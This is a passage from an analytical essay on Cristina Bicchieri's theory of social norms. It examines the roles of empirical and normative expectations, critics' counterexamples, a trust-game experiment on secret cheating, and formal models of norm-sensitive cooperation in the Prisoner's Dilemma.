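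The argument for requiring empirical expectations is stronger. When the people demanding a behavior don't practice it themselves, they can take advantage of anyone who complies. When one group imposes a norm on another, Bicchieri says, the empirical expectation concerns only the people who are supposed to obey it. This answers the obvious counterexample of a boss who lies to his staff but sacks anyone who lies to him. His staff may well be honest with him, but an employee needs to expect honesty from her colleagues, not from the boss. If she would be honest even among lying colleagues, purely to keep her job, she is treating the rule like a law backed by a fine and isn't following a social norm.

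Finally, if a person's preference doesn't depend on others at all, she either has a habit, such as wearing a coat in winter, or is following a moral rule. As an example of a moral rule, Bicchieri says that she herself would be horrified at the idea of killing someone she deeply disliked, even in a place with no laws or rights. The conditions don't separate habits from moral rules, since neither depends on what others do or think. The two differ in the person's reasons, such as keeping warm or believing that killing is wrong.

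A *convention*, such as the traders' hand signals, is a descriptive norm in which everyone wants to coordinate with the others, so anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. A fashion need not be a convention, because the trendsetters don't mind if nobody copies them.

| Kind of rule | Does the preference to comply depend on what others do? | Does it depend on what others think one ought to do? | Example |
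|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Helping to clear a shared ditch |
| Descriptive norm | Yes | No | Wearing a miniskirt in the 1960s |
| Convention | Yes | No | Traders' hand signals |
| Shared habit | No | No | Wearing a coat in winter |
| Moral rule | No | No | Not killing people one dislikes |

The middle columns show whether the preference *depends* on a belief, since people can have a belief that doesn't affect their preference. For example, the trader believes the others expect her to use the usual signals, but she uses them because she wants to sell her shares.

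The same rule can also belong in different rows for different people. Casual clothes on a Friday are an optional fashion for staff at one firm, while a teenage gang in Los Angeles may punish any member who dresses wrongly. Bicchieri adds that a religious man who wears a skullcap as a sign of his compact with God isn't following a convention, even if every man around him wears one.

Rules also move from one row to another over time. Footbinding in China may have started with a dancer at the palace of a Southern Tang emperor, or among slave traders who wanted to restrain women. It spread to all but the lowest classes as a sign of gentility. By then a family that refused to bind its daughters' feet faced exclusion, and nobody would marry the girls. Bicchieri thinks that conventions are especially likely to turn into social norms when they signal status, or when breaking them harms others, as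 reckless driving does.

### Norms without visible compliance

The Ik, who hunted in secret so that they wouldn't have to share, are harder to reconcile with the requirement of an empirical expectation. If nobody saw any sharing, it isn't obvious why an Ik hunter would have expected others to share.

An empirical expectation is best understood as a belief about what people do in situations where the rule applies. An Ik hunter could believe that anyone who met a neighbour while carrying meat would give some away, even though hunters took care that such meetings rarely happened. His secrecy makes sense only if he expected to lose part of the catch if he met someone, but it doesn't show why he would have shared it. He may have accepted that his neighbour had a claim to the meat, or he may only have wanted to avoid a quarrel. The Ik are therefore good evidence that a norm can affect behaviour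 even when people are rarely seen following it, but weaker evidence that it did so through the two beliefs Bicchieri describes.

Some philosophers would drop the empirical expectation. In their book *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood hold that a group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members have normative attitudes that support some principle, and a significant proportion know this. Such attitudes include judging that people should follow the principle and disapproving of those who don't. Their account doesn't require anyone to comply or to believe that others do.

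Brennan and his co-authors base one of their arguments on an imaginary people they call the Moldovans, a case Gaus (2014) describes in *Explaining Norms*, a review of their book. All the Moldovans think it wrong to urinate in a public swimming pool, know that the others agree, and feel guilty when they do it. They all do it anyway, and each wrongly thinks that the others don't. Brennan and his co-authors say that the Moldovans plainly have a norm against urinating in pools, so a norm can exist even when nobody complies with it.

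This is a good argument against defining a norm as something that most people do. It doesn't refute Bicchieri, because she requires only a belief that others comply, and the Moldovans have that belief. The difficulty for her is that they also have the normative expectation and still don't comply, which makes it doubtful that they have the conditional preference.

Bicchieri's distinction between a norm that exists and one that people follow can help here, but the story doesn't say whether the Moldovans would stop if others could tell. Suppose the pool's owner adds a dye that turns bright blue around anyone who urinates. If the Moldovans then stop, they are conditional followers who also need to believe that others might punish them. In an ordinary pool nobody can tell, so that condition isn't met, and the norm exists but they don't follow it. If they carry on despite the dye, they have no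 preference for complying even when they have every expectation Bicchieri mentions. She would then have to say that they have no social norm, only a personal normative belief that they all hold but don't act on.

Brennan and his co-authors would still call it a norm, and they have a reason to, since the Moldovans really do disapprove and their disapproval could affect what they do in other ways. Lawless points out that, on this view, disapproval can explain why people hide their violations even if it doesn't prevent them. Bicchieri can also explain the hiding, using the normative expectation, but she can't call it the effect of a social norm unless enough of the people hiding their violations would comply in the right conditions.

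The veil raises the opposite problem. If hardly any of the women believe that they ought to wear it, few have the supporting attitude that Brennan and his co-authors require. Nor can the women *know* that the others have it, because most of them don't. Their definition therefore seems to imply that there is no norm, although each woman thinks she is obeying one. Lawless reports that they consider it a weakness of Bicchieri's theory that it allows such norms, whereas he considers it a strength. His case is better, at least if the aim is to explain behaviour, because the women's false belief about one another accounts for what they wear, and a theory based only on real approval would leave that belief out.

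Brennan and his co-authors also describe a group in which everyone follows a rule while secretly wanting not to. They argue that these people don't desire to follow the rule, so Bicchieri's definition wrongly excludes it from being a social norm. But Bicchieri distinguishes preferring to comply with a norm from liking what it stands for. A woman may long to take off her veil and still prefer to keep it on, given what she thinks her neighbours believe.

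Gaus doubts that such cases should decide the matter. They test whether a definition matches how English speakers use the word "norm", and he thinks a model can be worth having even if it gets some odd cases wrong. He defends Bicchieri's model because it yields surprising predictions that experiments have supported. This is a sensible way to judge a theory meant to explain behaviour, but it makes the case for her definition depend on the quality of those experiments.

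Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, propose removing both expectations from the definition of a social norm. They argue that a group makes a norm by communicating support for it, often without words. People who use the London Underground, for example, know to stand on the right of an escalator because others tut at anyone who blocks the left. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare norms to promises, which exist because someone made them, whatever either party now thinks or expects. In their view, normative expectations are typically effects of a norm, and attitudes alone create social pressure but not a norm.

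This helps explain where normative expectations come from. People can't see each other's opinions, so they have to go by tuts, compliments and what others wear. They can be very wrong about the veil because the support people communicate may differ from the support they feel. But a tourist who hasn't noticed any tutting will stand on the left, however much communication there has been. Dietrich and Spiekermann may be right about what makes something a norm of the group, but to predict whether a particular passenger will follow it, we still have to know what she believes about the others.

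### Are moral rules really unconditional?

Bicchieri's distinction between social norms and moral rules depends on the claim that people follow moral rules whatever others do. She supports this claim with the excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" may excuse a club member who has stopped paying his dues, but "my whole unit did it" doesn't excuse a soldier who has murdered prisoners.

But in a footnote to *The Rules We Live By* she raises a doubt about her own claim. She imagines someone who lands in a community where murder happens daily and most people condone it. He would probably resist the violence at first, then respond to it, and finally commit it himself, as his guilt gradually gave way to complacency. She cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers as evidence that people's deepest principles can be fragile.

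One could reply that other people's conduct can *cause* someone to abandon a moral rule without his thinking it a good *reason* to. The club member cites the others' behaviour as his justification. The man in the violent community might have said at the outset that no number of murders would justify one of his own, and still have gradually given up the rule. This difference is real, but Bicchieri can't rely on it entirely, because she defines preferences by what people would choose if their beliefs changed. By that definition, a man who would end up killing if he lived among killers also has a conditional preference.

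How quickly people change may be a better guide to whether a norm is social or moral. A villager who hears that nobody is coming to the ditch can stay at home that same Saturday without any change in her character. The man in the footnote changes slowly, and becomes a different person as he does. If so, the distinction is one of degree. By 2014 Bicchieri claimed only that allegiance to moral norms "tends to be independent of what others do", and she called it debatable whether anyone can draw a sharp line.

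Rules of justice, such as respecting other people's property, fall close to that line. David Hume thought the obligation to keep them depends on expecting others to keep them too. Bicchieri agrees, so she classes them as social norms. Gaus finds the same idea in John Rawls, and argues that only some of morality is unconditional. A person can condemn slavery even if her whole society accepts it, and still think she has to respect property only where others do.

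Brennan and his co-authors distinguish social norms from moral norms by how people justify them. If the justification rests at least partly on what the group does, the norm is social. Their standard example is the custom among Oxford dons of passing the port to the left, which the dons defend as "the done thing". If the justification doesn't depend on any practice, the norm is moral. Gaus objects that the people whose attitudes make up a moral norm then can't coherently follow it. In their theory, following a norm means doing what it requires *because* the norm requires it. Someone who thinks that rape is wrong regardless of what any society accepts would contradict herself if she refrained from it because a norm required her to.

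Bicchieri avoids this result by asking what a person would do if others stopped complying, rather than how that person justifies the rule. The drawback is that the same rule can be a moral rule for one person and a social norm for her neighbour. If neither has ever stolen anything, the difference between them may not show until theft becomes common in their street.

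## What moves a person to comply once the expectations are in place?

Suppose a man is cutting a cake for himself and five friends, who are in the next room and won't see how much he eats before he brings in the plates. Like the cake-cutter in *The Rules We Live By*, he knows the rule of equal slices and has both the empirical and normative expectations, but he may still take more than his share.

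A man's beliefs about what others do and expect can't alone explain why he cuts equal slices, because a greedier man could have the same beliefs and still cut himself a larger one. If he cuts equal slices, he must also prefer to follow the rule.

He can have this preference without caring much about equality, and among people who give the eldest the biggest slice, he might do the same just as readily. We also can't tell from his preference why he has it.

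### Fear, approval and legitimacy

Bicchieri describes three reasons a person might comply. The man may fear that his friends will resent or punish him if he takes more. He may want to please them and enjoy their approval. Or he may accept that they are right to expect equal slices, which gives him a reason to cut them even if nobody would find out.

Someone who accepts an expectation as legitimate can still feel tempted to ignore it. If he does ignore it, he will think he owes an excuse, such as having missed lunch, even if only to himself. He will also think his friends would be entitled to tell him off, not just expect them to. A shopkeeper who pays protection money knows the gang will smash his windows if he stops, but he doesn't think the gang has any right to do so.

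Someone who complies because the expectation seems legitimate needs only version (b) of the normative expectation in the 2006 definition. People moved by fear or by a wish to please need version (b′), which adds possible sanctions. The wish to please belongs here because Bicchieri counts praise as a sanction. The same person can need different versions for different norms. They might return favours without any prospect of reward but clear the ditch only to avoid gossip.

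Anonymity weakens the first two reasons, fear and the desire to please others. Someone whom nobody can catch has nothing to fear. A person who wants to please others needs them to learn what she did, or at least needs her action to make a noticeable difference to them. If she pays five pounds into a large public fund that nobody checks, others will neither learn of it nor notice a difference. Bicchieri concludes that only seeing the expectations as legitimate can motivate such a contributor. Not everyone has to be motivated this way, but she thinks a norm that people can break unseen will survive only if a critical number are.

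Bicchieri gives legitimacy a smaller role in her 2014 paper. She combines (b) and (b′) into one condition, that others think one ought to comply and may sanction behaviour. She also says that defecting on a cooperator stops being attractive because it triggers sanctions, and she mentions legitimacy in a footnote, as a kind of internal sanction. These changes bring her closer to the sanctions theory she rejects elsewhere in the paper, and make it harder to explain why anyone complies in secret. The 2006 version is better on this point because it treats accepting a claim as a reason in its own right.

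### Suckers and crooks

A person may also share a cake fairly out of kindness. To distinguish kindness from following a norm, Bicchieri compares how different people would rank the four outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator, whom she calls the "sucker", gets 0 and the defector, the "crook", gets 4.

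| Self's motive | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | Being the crook | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being the sucker |
| Altruism | Being the sucker | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being the crook |
| Benevolence | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being the sucker | Being the crook |
| Following a norm of cooperation | Both cooperate | Both defect | Being the crook | Being the sucker |

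A narrowly self-interested player ranks the outcomes by her own money. A pure altruist ranks them by the other player's money, regardless of her own. Bicchieri's example is someone who donates part of her liver to a stranger. A benevolent player cares about both players and may enjoy feeling good about herself. She would rather lose out than cheat someone, provided the loss isn't too large. The norm follower's ranking applies only when she has the required expectations. She wants neither to exploit a cooperator nor to be exploited.

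Altruists are easy to identify. An altruist will cooperate even if the experimenter tells her that her partner has already defected, because cooperating gives the partner 4 instead of 1. Benevolent people and norm followers are harder to tell apart, since both like mutual cooperation best and both prefer mutual defection to cooperating while the partner defects.

Bicchieri proposes a two-stage experiment. The researcher first finds people who cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas whenever they expect their partners to cooperate. Each of them then plays a game in which her partner moves second and has to do the opposite of what she does, so she can either cooperate and be the sucker or defect and be the crook. A benevolent person should choose to be the sucker if the cost is modest, but someone who cooperated only because of a norm has no reason to.

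The first stage can already rule out a fixed concern for the partner as a player's motive for cooperating. Suppose a player values each unit of her partner's money at a fixed fraction *w* of a unit of her own. If she expects her partner to cooperate, she compares 3 + 3*w* for cooperating with 4 for defecting. If she expects her partner to defect, she compares 4*w* with 1 + *w*. In both cases cooperating is better exactly when *w* is more than one third, so with these payoffs she either always cooperates or never does. Anyone who cooperates only when she expects cooperation must have another motive, though it could be a dislike of unequal payoffs instead of a norm.

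The second stage is less decisive. With Bicchieri's payoffs, the player must either keep 4 or give all 4 away, so the test amounts to a dictator game in which nobody can split the money. A fairly kind person might keep it because she objects to getting nothing. Bicchieri adds that a norm follower might agree to be the sucker if the other person would otherwise lose a great deal. A defender who can appeal to either the player's own loss or the partner's could explain almost any result, unless the researcher fixes the stakes and the prediction beforehand. Some people are also both benevolent and norm followers, and Bicchieri says that for them the two rankings coincide.

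Bicchieri suggests another difference between benevolent people and norm followers that may be easier to test. In a large anonymous group, where one contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody, benevolent people should contribute less, while norm followers should contribute as before. By her own reasoning, though, only norm followers who comply because they consider others' expectations legitimate should do so, since the rest lose their reason to comply when nobody can see or feel the effect.

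Bicchieri argues that the reason people cooperate matters, to policymakers among others. Many economists would disagree, because they take cooperation to "reveal" a preference for outcomes that take others into account, whatever the reason behind it. In her view, benevolence towards people close to us is fairly stable and fades with social distance, whereas generosity towards strangers varies with what we expect of them. A charity could therefore lose donors by announcing that few people give if those donors were following a norm, but not if they gave out of kindness.

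### Guilt

Someone who returns money she could safely have kept may do so because she would feel guilty keeping it. In *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, the social theorist Elster (1989) says that anxiety and guilt sustain social norms, as do other people's approval and disapproval. If guilt is enough to make people comply, legitimacy may seem unnecessary.

Bicchieri concludes that people comply because they judge that others have a right to expect it, and not because of guilt or resentment. Both emotions depend on that judgement. In her example, a man among liars feels no guilt about lying back, because he doesn't think anyone is entitled to the truth from him. Similarly, it makes no sense to resent a computer for breaking down, but we may reasonably resent the seller if he knew about the fault and kept quiet.

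The last step doesn't follow. Bicchieri's argument shows that guilt can't replace legitimate expectations in the explanation, but guilt may still play a part. A driver may brake because he is afraid, even though he is afraid because he has seen a child in the road. In the same way, a person might judge that her friends have a fair claim, foresee that she would feel guilty if she ignored it, and comply to avoid the guilt.

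*A Dynamic Model of Belief-Dependent Conformity to Social Norms* (Sontuoso, 2013) combines the two in a formal model inspired by Bicchieri's account. A player in the model cares about her money but also anticipates feeling bad if she breaks a rule and leaves others with less than they expected. How bad she expects to feel depends on how sensitive she is and how much the others lose. She anticipates this feeling only if she knows of a rule that applies and believes all the other players know of it and will follow it.

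A simplified version of the model, applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how this works. Suppose the two players, Self and Other, know a norm of cooperation and each expects the other to follow it, so Other expects to get 3. If Self defects, Other gets 0, which is 3 less than he expected. Let *k* be the amount of money Self would give up to avoid the bad feeling she gets from each unit of Other's loss. Defecting is then worth 4 − 3*k* to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates if *k* is more than one third. If she expects Other to defect, she no longer anticipates the bad feeling. Defecting now gives her 1 and cooperating gives her 0, so she defects however large *k* is.

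In this model, Self's preference is conditional even though guilt makes her act on it. Guilt is therefore better understood as one way expectations can move people to comply than as a competing explanation.

### The wish not to disappoint

The economist Robert Sugden offers a different explanation, which does not depend on people judging the expectations legitimate. On his "resentment hypothesis", people comply because they dislike being resented. Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015), in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, illustrate this with a traveller in the United States who has learned that diners usually leave a 15 per cent tip. The waiter expects a tip and will be disappointed and resentful if the traveller leaves nothing, so he tips to avoid that resentment. The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg have a related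 theory of *guilt aversion*, in which people feel guilty for leaving others with less than they expected.

In both theories, other people's predictions about what a person will do motivate him to comply. The traveller has the same motive to tip whether the waiter thinks he ought to or merely thinks he will. If Sugden is right, Bicchieri's normative expectations are just a special kind of prediction about behaviour.

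Bicchieri replies that we may hate to disappoint our family and friends, but we care less about disappointing strangers, especially when pleasing them requires a sacrifice. She thinks we need norms among strangers but not in close relationships, so an aversion to disappointing people would be weakest where norms are needed. If people in a large anonymous group do what others expect, it must be because they find the expectation reasonable.

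How quickly this aversion fades is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests that people are reluctant to disappoint even a partner in an experiment. In *Facing expectations*, dictators could adjust how much they gave to match what their partners expected. A significant share were willing to do so, provided the expectation was reasonable. *Facing expectations* concludes that people are averse to disappointing others, which favours Sugden. But the dictators did not feel bound by every expectation, which favours Bicchieri. The two views are also closer than her 2006 criticism implies, since her 2014 footnote on legitimacy cites Sugden in support.

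### An experiment with a way to cheat unseen

Andrighetto and her colleagues designed their experiment to find out which kind of expectation moves people who could break a norm without anyone knowing. They adapted a game by Charness and Dufwenberg for two players, an investor and a trustee. If the investor stays out, each player gets €5. If he goes in, the trustee chooses between two options:

- She can keep the money, which gives her €14 and the investor nothing.
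- She can roll a die, which gives her €10 and gives the investor €12 with a probability of five in six. Otherwise the investor gets nothing.

Rolling the die, the cooperative choice, costs the trustee €4. Before the investor decides, the trustee can send him a written message, which may include a non-binding promise to roll. In the original game, an investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the trustee had kept the money or rolled an unlucky number.

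Andrighetto and colleagues changed the game so that the investor learned at the end what the trustee had chosen, which gave a trustee who cared about the investor's opinion a reason to roll. In some treatments, they also gave trustees a secret "exit" that paid the trustee €13 and the investor nothing, while the investor believed he had merely been unlucky. The trustees found out about the exit only after sending their messages, and the investors never did.

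The exit separates people by their motives. A trustee who cares only about money keeps it all and gets €14. One who mainly wants the investor to think well of her can take the exit, which costs her €1 and deceives him. A trustee who rolls instead gives up €3 more than she needed to protect her reputation, so the researchers infer that she wants to do what others expect of her.

The experiment took place at LUISS University in Rome in 2013, with 318 students. Investors and trustees sat in separate rooms, and no one took part in more than one session. Trustees made their choices without knowing whether their investors had invested. In the three main treatments, trustees chose as follows.

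| Treatment | Trustees | Rolled | Took the exit | Kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, no exit | 39 | 21 | Not available | 18 |
| Message and exit | 40 | 13 | 8 | 19 |
| Exit, no message | 40 | 7 | 9 | 24 |

Of the trustees who could send messages, 54 per cent rolled when there was no exit and 33 per cent when there was one. The share who openly kept the money hardly changed, from 46 per cent without an exit to 48 per cent with one. Andrighetto and her colleagues conclude that the trustees who took the exit would otherwise have rolled to protect their reputation. If so, about three-fifths of those who cooperated when observed would also have cooperated unobserved.

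With the exit available, trustees also rolled more often if they could send a message (33 per cent) than if they couldn't (18 per cent). Trustees who promised to roll were more likely to do it, but those who wrote about fairness or mutual benefit weren't. The researchers take this as a sign that messages brought a norm of promise-keeping to mind.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. If the exit had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance with a probability of 0.028. For messages, the probability was 0.062. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double both figures. The messages also happened to contain promises 70 per cent of the time in the treatment without an exit, but only 43 per cent of the time in the treatment with one. The exit can't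 have caused this difference, because trustees didn't yet know about it. But promises were associated with rolling, so some of the fall in rolling may be due to there being fewer promises.

To find out which expectations mattered, the researchers questioned the trustees after they had chosen. Trustees guessed how many trustees the investors expected to roll, how many investors felt entitled to a roll, and how many other trustees thought they ought to roll. They earned an extra €5 for each guess within five percentage points of the truth. They also said whether they themselves thought they ought to roll.

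In the treatment with messages and an exit, rolling had a slightly negative correlation with trustees' belief that investors had predicted it (−0.11), which could easily be chance. Rolling was positively correlated with the belief that investors felt entitled to it (0.29) and with the belief that other trustees thought one ought to roll (0.33). When there was no exit, rolling was strongly correlated with what trustees thought investors had predicted (0.49) and only weakly with the two normative beliefs (0.20 and 0.23). The researchers conclude that when nobody can find out what people did, people comply because they accept others' normative expectations as legitimate, not because they are averse to disappointing anyone's predictions.

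The evidence supports this only weakly. A correlation of about 0.3 means that trustees' beliefs account for roughly a tenth of the variation in whether they rolled. With 40 trustees, only the correlation with other trustees' opinions was significant at the usual level, although trustees who kept the money were also significantly less likely to think that investors felt entitled to a roll. Trustees may also have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done.

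More importantly, rolling was about as closely correlated with the trustee's own view of what she ought to do (0.29) as with her beliefs about what others thought. So we can't tell whether trustees were responding to other people's opinions or to their own, a problem shared by the experiments on moral preferences. Nobody asked the trustees whether investors were right to feel entitled, either. A trustee could believe that most investors felt entitled to a roll and think they were wrong to. The correlation with trustees' own views suggests that many who rolled did accept the claim, but if so, it is hard to say what the investors' opinion added.

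Some trustees may also have rolled when the exit was available because taking it meant deceiving the investor. A trustee who wanted his good opinion but hated lying would have rolled, even if she cared about neither his expectations nor his legitimate claims.

Andrighetto and her colleagues also ran Charness and Dufwenberg's original game with another 40 pairs. Charness and Dufwenberg had found that trustees who rolled the die tended to believe more strongly that investors expected them to. Andrighetto's team found no significant correlation between trustees' choices and these beliefs, and they cite two other teams who found none either. They suggest that trustees in the original experiment may have doubted that their choices were secret, because they sat in the same room as the investors. These results count against guilt aversion, at least among strangers. The researchers allow that it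 may matter more between friends. They also distinguish guilt about harming someone from guilt about breaking a norm, which a religious Jew may feel after eating pork alone, even though this harms nobody.

The results from Rome seem to conflict with the experiment by Schram and Charness, in which advice about what dictators ought to do made them more generous only when their choices were public. The difference may be that the advice came from uninvolved people, whereas many of the trustees in Rome had promised something to a particular investor, which gave that investor an obvious claim. If so, people can be moved by an expectation they consider legitimate even when they act in secret, but they may need a better reason to consider it legitimate than the opinion of strangers.

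### Is a person moved by legitimacy still a conditional follower?

A person can follow a social norm even when nobody can find out whether she complies, because Bicchieri's conditions concern what she believes about others, not whether they can see her. Complying in secret therefore doesn't show that she is following a moral rule, which she would follow whatever others did or thought. A trustee who rolls in secret might keep the money instead if she learned that trustees always keep it and that no investor expects otherwise.

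Bicchieri's requirement of an empirical expectation is fairly safe. She describes a man among liars who stops thinking that people have a right to the truth from him once he expects them to lie. In 2006 she suggests that we may regard a norm of justice as legitimate because we see how important it is to society, and that its value depends on most people following it. In 2014 she gives a less flattering explanation, that people tend to go from believing something is usually done to believing it ought to be done, and that the "rights" they feel have no foundation deeper than habit. On either explanation, people are likely to stop seeing an expectation as legitimate once others stop complying.

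The normative expectation is more vulnerable. In the 1990s and early 2000s Antanas Mockus, as mayor of Bogotá, had the city's total water use announced on television. Households couldn't see each other's use, but they could tell whether people in general were saving water. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, uses this case to illustrate *quasi-moral norms*, which people follow because they observe that others do, even when nobody observes them. He reserves the term "social norm" for rules that people follow because others can see what they do. By his definitions, someone who saves water in secret because others are saving it isn't following a social norm.

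Suppose a woman in Bogotá also believes her neighbours think she ought to save water, and she regards their expectation as legitimate because it is only fair to save when others do. If fairness is her reason for saving, their opinion makes no difference to what she does, and she is like the woman who cleans a shared bathroom only if her flatmates take their turns. Bicchieri herself argues that we find other people's *moral* expectations reasonable because we find the moral rule reasonable, so we obey because of the rule, not because of what they expect. The same argument seems to apply to the woman in Bogotá.

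Bicchieri could reply that some claims are legitimate only because other people make them, and disappear when those people withdraw them. If I have promised to help you move house and you tell me not to bother, I am free to stay at home. The experiment in Rome could test for this by adding a message in which some investors tell their trustees they are welcome to keep the money. Trustees who had been responding to the investor's claim would then have no reason to roll. Those who still rolled would be acting on their own idea of fairness, or out of kindness, and their preference would not depend on the normative expectation.

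## How can a norm make cooperation the best choice?

A preference for following a norm, whatever the reason for it, changes how someone ranks the outcomes of a game. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who follows a norm of cooperation wants to cooperate if she expects the other player to cooperate, and to defect if she expects him to defect.

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri describes the norm as changing the game. When both players follow the norm, they face a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Both players prefer the cooperative equilibrium, but neither wants to cooperate alone. The sums of money stay the same, and a player who doesn't follow the norm still faces the original dilemma.

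A convention, such as the traders' hand signals, selects one of several equilibria that already exist. Mutual cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium, so a norm has to make it one by giving people a preference they wouldn't otherwise have. Bicchieri therefore holds that a social norm never solves an *original* coordination problem, even though the people who follow it end up with a coordination problem.

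Whether "never" is right depends on which games count as mixed-motive. Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms: Repeated Interactions, Punishment, and Context Dependence*, point out that Bicchieri's description of them fits most games. It fits the couple choosing between golf and opera, whose interests partly conflict but who both gain by meeting. The economist Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, imagines a society that settles such choices by letting the man decide. The woman needs no new preference to follow this rule, since she would rather join him than go out alone. But her neighbours may still think she ought to follow it and criticise her if she refuses. Bicchieri can call this rule a convention, though it looks much like a social norm.

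### Putting a price on a breach

In an appendix to the chapter, Bicchieri gives a formula for a norm follower's preferences:

*U* = *π* − *k* × *L*

*U* is the player's utility, a measure of how much she prefers an outcome. The other terms are as follows:

- *π* is her material payoff, the money she gets.
- *L* is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone except the person who committed it. To find a player's loss, we take what he would have received if the norm-breaker had complied and subtract what he actually receives. If nobody breaks the norm, *L* is zero.
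- *k* is her sensitivity to the norm, the amount of money she would give up to avoid one unit of loss. Someone with a *k* of zero cares only about her own money.

The formula also needs a definition of breaking the norm. Bicchieri treats a norm as a function from what the other players do to what a player ought to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the norm requires Self to cooperate if Other cooperates but requires nothing of her if he defects, so neither player breaks the norm if both defect.

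The payoffs are the same as in the earlier examples, so every breach reduces the victim's payoff by 3. The table gives Self's utility under the published formula, which counts breaches by either player, and under a simpler version that counts only Self's breaches.

| Outcome | Self's money | Utility if either player's breach counts | Utility if only Self's breach counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
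| Self cooperates, Other defects | 0 | −3*k* | 0 |
| Self defects, Other cooperates | 4 | 4 − 3*k* | 4 − 3*k* |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, Self does better to cooperate if she is sure that Other will cooperate and her *k* is more than 1/3, as in Sontuoso's model of guilt. If she is sure that Other will defect, she does better to defect. So the game has two equilibria as long as both players have a *k* above 1/3, one where both cooperate and one where both defect.

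A player can be sensitive enough to cooperate without having the full ranking that Bicchieri attributes to a norm follower. With a *k* of 1/2, for example, Self gets 2.5 from exploiting a cooperator and 1 from mutual defection. She prefers mutual defection only if her *k* is above 1.

### Cooperating with a stranger

Self is seldom certain what a stranger will do. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that Other will cooperate. If only her own breach counts, cooperating gives her an expected utility of 3*p*, and defecting gives her (4 − 3*k*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when

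*p* ≥ 1/(3*k*).

A player with a *k* of 1 therefore cooperates if she thinks there is at least a one in three chance that Other will.

Under the published formula, cooperating is riskier. If Other defects, Self doesn't just end up with no money, because she also minds that he has broken the norm at her expense. Her expected utility from cooperating is 3*p* − 3*k*(1 − *p*), and cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

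*p* ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6*k*).

With a *k* of 1, she now needs a two in three chance that Other will cooperate. Under the published formula, no player cooperates unless she thinks Other is more likely than not to cooperate, because a higher *k* strengthens both her dislike of cheating and her dislike of being cheated. If the formula counted only her own violations, a very sensitive player would cooperate even with someone who would probably defect.

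Bicchieri intends this, since she says that someone sensitive to a norm dislikes both violating it and being the victim of a violation. But the two dislikes may differ in strength. Let *a* be Self's sensitivity to her own breaches and *b* her sensitivity to Other's. She then cooperates when *p* is at least (1 + 3*b*)/(3*a* + 3*b*). If *a* is 1, the lowest *p* at which she cooperates rises from 1/3 when *b* is 0 to 2/3 when *b* is 1 and 7/9 when *b* is 2. Two people who are equally reluctant to cheat may therefore behave very differently with strangers if one of them minds being cheated more.

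Grose and Paternotte report a related objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Nobody would punish Self for Other's breach, so a formula that lowers Self's utility when Other defects can't simply represent a fear of punishment.

The examples below use the published formula, but not the threshold that Bicchieri states in her appendix. There she takes payoffs of 2, 0, 4 and 1 and a *k* of 2, and concludes that a player will cooperate if the probability of meeting another norm follower is above 1/2. The utilities she prints for this example give a threshold of 5/7, and 1/2 is only the limit as *k* grows. This slip doesn't undermine the theory, but anyone who tested the formula with a threshold of 1/2 would predict cooperation in cases where the formula implies defection.

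Bicchieri describes Self's uncertainty as a *Bayesian game*, in which players don't know what type of person they face and must decide based on how likely each type is. Other may be a norm follower, or he may be someone who sees an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and defects. Bicchieri argues that Self will cooperate if she thinks Other is sufficiently likely to be a norm follower.

This step needs a further assumption, because a norm follower who expects defection will defect. Even when everyone in a group is a norm follower and everyone knows it, universal defection is still an equilibrium. So Self has to believe both that Other is a norm follower and that Other expects her to cooperate. Grose and Paternotte distinguish two roles that expectations play in Bicchieri's theory. They trigger the preference for following the norm, and they guide a player's choice in the resulting game.

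### Why cooperation starts high and then collapses

When people play a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly in the laboratory, many of them cooperate at first. Bicchieri notes from experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that cooperation then falls steeply once some players defect. Her explanation is that people start with a cooperative norm as their default and expect others to follow it. When they see defections, they lower their estimate of how many people follow the norm, and many go back to playing the original dilemma.

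In a hypothetical example of how quickly this can happen, ten people play in random pairs, and after each round everyone learns how many cooperated. Before the first round, each player expects nine in ten of the others to cooperate. After that, each expects the others to do what they did in the previous round.

| Number of players | *k* | Chance of cooperation they need | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
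|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No chance is enough | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 2 | 2 | 58% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Total cooperating** | | | **8** | **5** | **0** |

In the first round, eight people cooperate. Each of them then learns that seven of the other nine players (78 per cent) also cooperated. This is too few for the three players with a *k* of 0.5, who defect in the second round. Each of the five remaining cooperators then finds that only four of the other nine cooperated, and all five stop cooperating. Two selfish players have ended cooperation in the whole group, although nobody's sensitivity to the norm has changed.

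If players minded only their own breaches, the same eight people would cooperate indefinitely. The three least sensitive norm followers would need a 67 per cent chance that others cooperate, and they would still see a 78 per cent chance. In this group, cooperation collapses because people mind being cheated. This is a good reason to prefer the published formula, even though it treats the dislike of cheating and of being cheated as equally strong.

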